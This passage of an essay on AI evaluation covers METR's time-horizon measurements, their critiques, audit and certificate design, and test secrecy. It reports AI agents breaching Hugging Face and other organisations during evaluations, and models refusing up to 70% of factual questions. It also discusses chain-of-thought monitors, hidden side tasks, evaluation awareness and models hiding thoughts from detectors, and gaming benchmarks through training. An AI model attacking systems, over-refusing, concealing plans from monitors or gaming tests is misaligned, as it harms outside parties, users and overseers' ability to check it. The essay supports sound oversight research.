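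Changes in people's behavior can also make a method obsolete. To measure how much AI speeds up programmers, METR used to randomly allow or forbid its use on each task. In the latest trial, some developers refused to take part or left out tasks they expected AI to speed up, so the measured speedup was probably too low. Many also ran several AI agents at once, which made it unclear how long any single task had taken. METR now considers the method unreliable.

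### From a fault to a new test

Outsiders find many of the faults in these methods when they have the data. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyses METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Fithian recommends publishing diagnostic plots alongside time horizons, especially when a suite gains longer tasks.

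ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested how uncertainty in the human completion times affects METR's results. The time it takes for horizons to double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. The analysis did not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which would also bias the doubling time. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this.

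When a method is found to be faulty, someone has to report it. After a model exceeded the range its method could measure, METR put a warning on the same chart as the model's result. A government institute may be unable to report such faults, as CAISI was after the administration stopped it from publishing.

Companies were slower to report the summer's breaches. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face on 11–13 July 2026 during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI traced the attack to them on 20 July and published a technical report on 26 August, the same day that METR and Redwood Research published outside investigations. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April. In both cases the evaluations caused harm, so other evaluators needed the details quickly to check their own test environments. The delay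 was partly due to the investigations, but a company can warn others about a faulty environment before it knows why its agents attacked.

Building a replacement takes even longer. METR published its next major update on 20 November, 28 weeks after the warning. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the results, and its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article.

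Long tasks are expensive because people have to do them first. The table assumes that the horizon starts at 16 hours and doubles every four months, and that three people complete each of 30 new tasks. A person-year is 1,800 hours:

| Length of the new tasks | Months until models catch up | Hours of human work | Person-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 hours | 4 | 2,880 | 1.6 |
| 160 hours | 13 | 14,400 | 8 |
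| 640 hours | 21 | 57,600 | 32 |
| 1,800 hours | 27 | 162,000 | 90 |

Each doubling in task length keeps the tests useful for another four months and costs twice as much as the last. Timing people on the longest tasks would also take a year, during which AI's time horizon, the length of task it can complete, would grow eightfold. Most of this work needs skilled programmers rather than safety specialists, so more funding could get it done. METR's cheaper option is to estimate how long a task would take a person. Only five of the 31 long tasks in its January suite had measured human times.

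AI systems don't yet help much with designing new evaluations. METR asked models to invent some, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, another test of judgement. Agents can build and run a test that someone has described, but the same few experts still have to come up with the idea.

The new test then needs validation. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to establish that an evaluation measures what it is supposed to measure and that its conditions resemble real use. Even a familiar test takes a lot of work to run. METR first adjusts the agent's software on a small set of tasks, then has the agent attempt each task in a larger set six times. It searches the results for cheating, and several people review the suspicious runs. The thousand or so runs should take about a day, but the whole process usually takes at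 least one to two weeks because of broken infrastructure and faulty tasks. METR doesn't have the staff to do this for every model. By September 2026, it had not published time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

People disagree about whether METR's tasks resemble real use. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that automatic scoring favours clear-cut tasks over messier everyday work. Naam compares METR's trend with internal data from OpenAI and Google, where AI completes much shorter tasks. The length of OpenAI's internal tasks that AI completed 80% of the time also grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the trend predicted.

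METR accepts much of this, saying that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work and that agents do worse when people judge the whole result. It has also found similar exponential trends in other fields, starting from different levels. Naam's comparison is a good reason not to equate a 16-hour horizon with two days of an employee's work. It is a weaker reason to ignore the test when judging danger, because an attacker can automatically check the results of some dangerous tasks, such as breaking into a computer.

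Confidential evidence makes validation harder, as redactions did in METR's report on Anthropic. Ajeya Cotra of METR agreed that the debate needs "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

Standards bodies move more slowly than any of these groups. CEN and CENELEC, which write European standards, missed an April 2025 deadline for standards to support the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems. Evaluators have moved faster by writing their own standards. The AI Evaluator Forum, which METR helped launch, produced AEF-1, a baseline for how developers and evaluators work together. It requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest and lets them choose their own metrics, but it doesn't specify which tests are good enough. Brundage and colleagues say that no accepted set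 of audit criteria is detailed enough for frontier AI.

Nobody is responsible for retiring an old test. OpenAI said in February 2026 that SWE-bench Verified had lost its value, but the research group Epoch AI did not rate it "Flawed" until September. Companies have little reason to drop a benchmark that still makes their new model look good.

A careful evaluator also runs the old and new tests side by side for a while. In January, METR added long tasks and, as *METR Time Horizons* notes, removed some flawed ones. The change cut its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89, which raised the implied growth from tenfold a year to about seventeenfold. Without results from both tests, readers could have mistaken the change of test for faster progress in AI.

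### Sharing the work

Governments began to coordinate their testing in November 2024, when nine countries and the European Union launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In its first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B. Later exercises covered several languages and AI agents. The most useful finding was that small differences in method could noticeably change a model's score. If two institutes disagree about a model, they therefore have to compare their test set-ups before drawing conclusions about it.

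Shared software removes some of those differences. UK AISI gives away its evaluation software, Inspect, so a team can rerun another team's test without rebuilding it. METR moved to Inspect with its January update, according to PulseAugur's *METR updates AI time horizon estimates with new tasks and infrastructure*. METR repeated enough of its measurements to find that the move explained only a small part of the changes in its results, a check few organisations make when they change software.

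The Frontier Model Forum is an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Its members agreed in 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, and the forum publishes reports on testing practice. This can spread warnings that companies would otherwise keep from their competitors. But members decide what to share, and outsiders can't tell how often they share anything important.

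In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to cooperate with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models refused up to 70% of questions in a test of factual accuracy, which reduced their errors but made them less useful. Each company could see how its models did on tests it hadn't designed them to pass. The exercise covered only models already on sale, so the results couldn't influence the decision to release them.

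### Rules that allow for change

A law that required developers to report a time horizon on METR's January suite would have been out of date by May. The EU Code of Practice avoids this problem by requiring "state-of-the-art" evaluations without naming specific ones. When a better method appears, companies that signed the code have to use it, without legislators having to amend anything.

Under this wording, someone has to decide what the state of the art is, and a company's lawyers may disagree with the EU AI Office's small safety unit. The rule also doesn't help when no adequate method exists. Between May and November 2026, the best-known measure of agents' abilities couldn't reliably rank the strongest models, yet a company could have used it and complied fully with the code.

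Brundage and colleagues propose timing each check by how fast its subject changes. Auditors would examine a company's management, safety culture and security once or twice a year. A new training run, a release or a serious incident would trigger its own review. Automatic monitoring would cover things that can change daily, such as a model's settings and how it responds to customers. A lead auditor would combine the evidence.

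An annual audit alone would be far too slow to keep up with new models. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and had also released Astra 6.2 by 26 November, as Zvi notes in *AI #196*. Findings about the September model, including the one about its chain of thought, may not hold for its successor.

Brundage and colleagues suggest certificates that lapse when the facts behind them change. Each certificate would list the model version, its safety settings and how customers access it, and define which changes require a new review. Similarly, an aviation company that no longer meets the requirements after a change must apply for an amended approval. But AI companies change their products much more often than airlines do, and there is no agreement on how large a change should end a certificate.

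A very sensitive trigger for withdrawing a certificate would cause false alarms. Suppose a model safely handles 95% of test requests, the auditor tests it every week with 500 new ones, and the certificate lapses if the score is more than two points below the original. Even if the model never changed, chance alone would end the certificate about once a year. A looser trigger would avoid this but miss gradual deterioration. The auditor could instead retest with several thousand requests before withdrawing a certificate, which takes little work when the scoring is automatic.

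Safety cases can also have an expiry date built in. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. If it states its assumptions, other people can see when it stops being valid. OpenAI took this approach in September 2026. In the monitoring example, a developer might claim that its monitor catches at least 80% of harmful plans, assuming it recognises 95% of those it can read. The claim holds only while at least 84% of harmful plans appear in the chain of thought. If the share is lower for a new model, the developer needs a better monitor or other safeguards before it can make the same claim.

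The 84% is hard to measure because a monitor can't detect a plan that never appears in the reasoning. METR has studied this by giving agents a hidden side task along with their normal work and checking whether a monitor detects it, with and without access to the agent's reasoning. Developers could repeat such an experiment for every new model to detect a general decline in the readability of models' reasoning. However, a model that reasons openly about an assigned side task might still conceal a plan of its own.

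### Publishing tests or keeping them secret

A developer that knows a test's topics can train its model to pass, sometimes by accident, without having seen the questions. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the best models of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, that METR had only 14 tasks in that range, and that it had published every task's topic. Suppose a model completes 7 of the 14, which take about two hours each, and training on similar problems teaches it three more. If the estimate depended on these tasks alone, with b = 1, the horizon would rise from two hours to five, even if the model had become no better at anything else.

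A commenter replied that the exponential trend doesn't depend on these few tasks, because it goes back six years and appears in other datasets. That is a good defence of the trend, but someone deciding whether to release a model needs an accurate figure for that model.

Secrecy also prevents outsiders from correcting a test's faults. Anyone could inspect the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and their faults still took 18 months to come out. A secret test with the same faults might have stayed in use longer. METR compromises by publishing its analysis code and results but keeping some tasks private, and it runs those only with providers that don't store them. Fithian and ErnestScribbler could therefore check METR's statistics, but not whether each private task is fair. A second evaluator who had signed a confidentiality agreement could check that.

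Sharing private tests more widely increases the chance of a leak. If each of the international network's ten original members had a 3% chance a year of leaking a test, the chance of at least one leak in a given year would be 26%. The institutes could instead share the method and have each write its own questions. This costs more, but it would show whether a result depends on a particular set of questions.

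Secrecy offers little protection against evaluation awareness, because a model can recognise an artificial situation it has never seen before. METR is considering highly realistic simulations, though it doesn't know whether they are feasible, and tools that detect when a model is thinking about being tested. If developers trained their models against such a tool, the models might learn to hide the thought instead, so evaluators have a reason to keep these tools secret too.

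Once evaluators have replaced a test, they can usually publish the old questions, which lets outsiders find mistakes before evaluators repeat them in the next version. Tests on biological weapons are an exception, because the questions and answers could help an attacker long after every model can pass.
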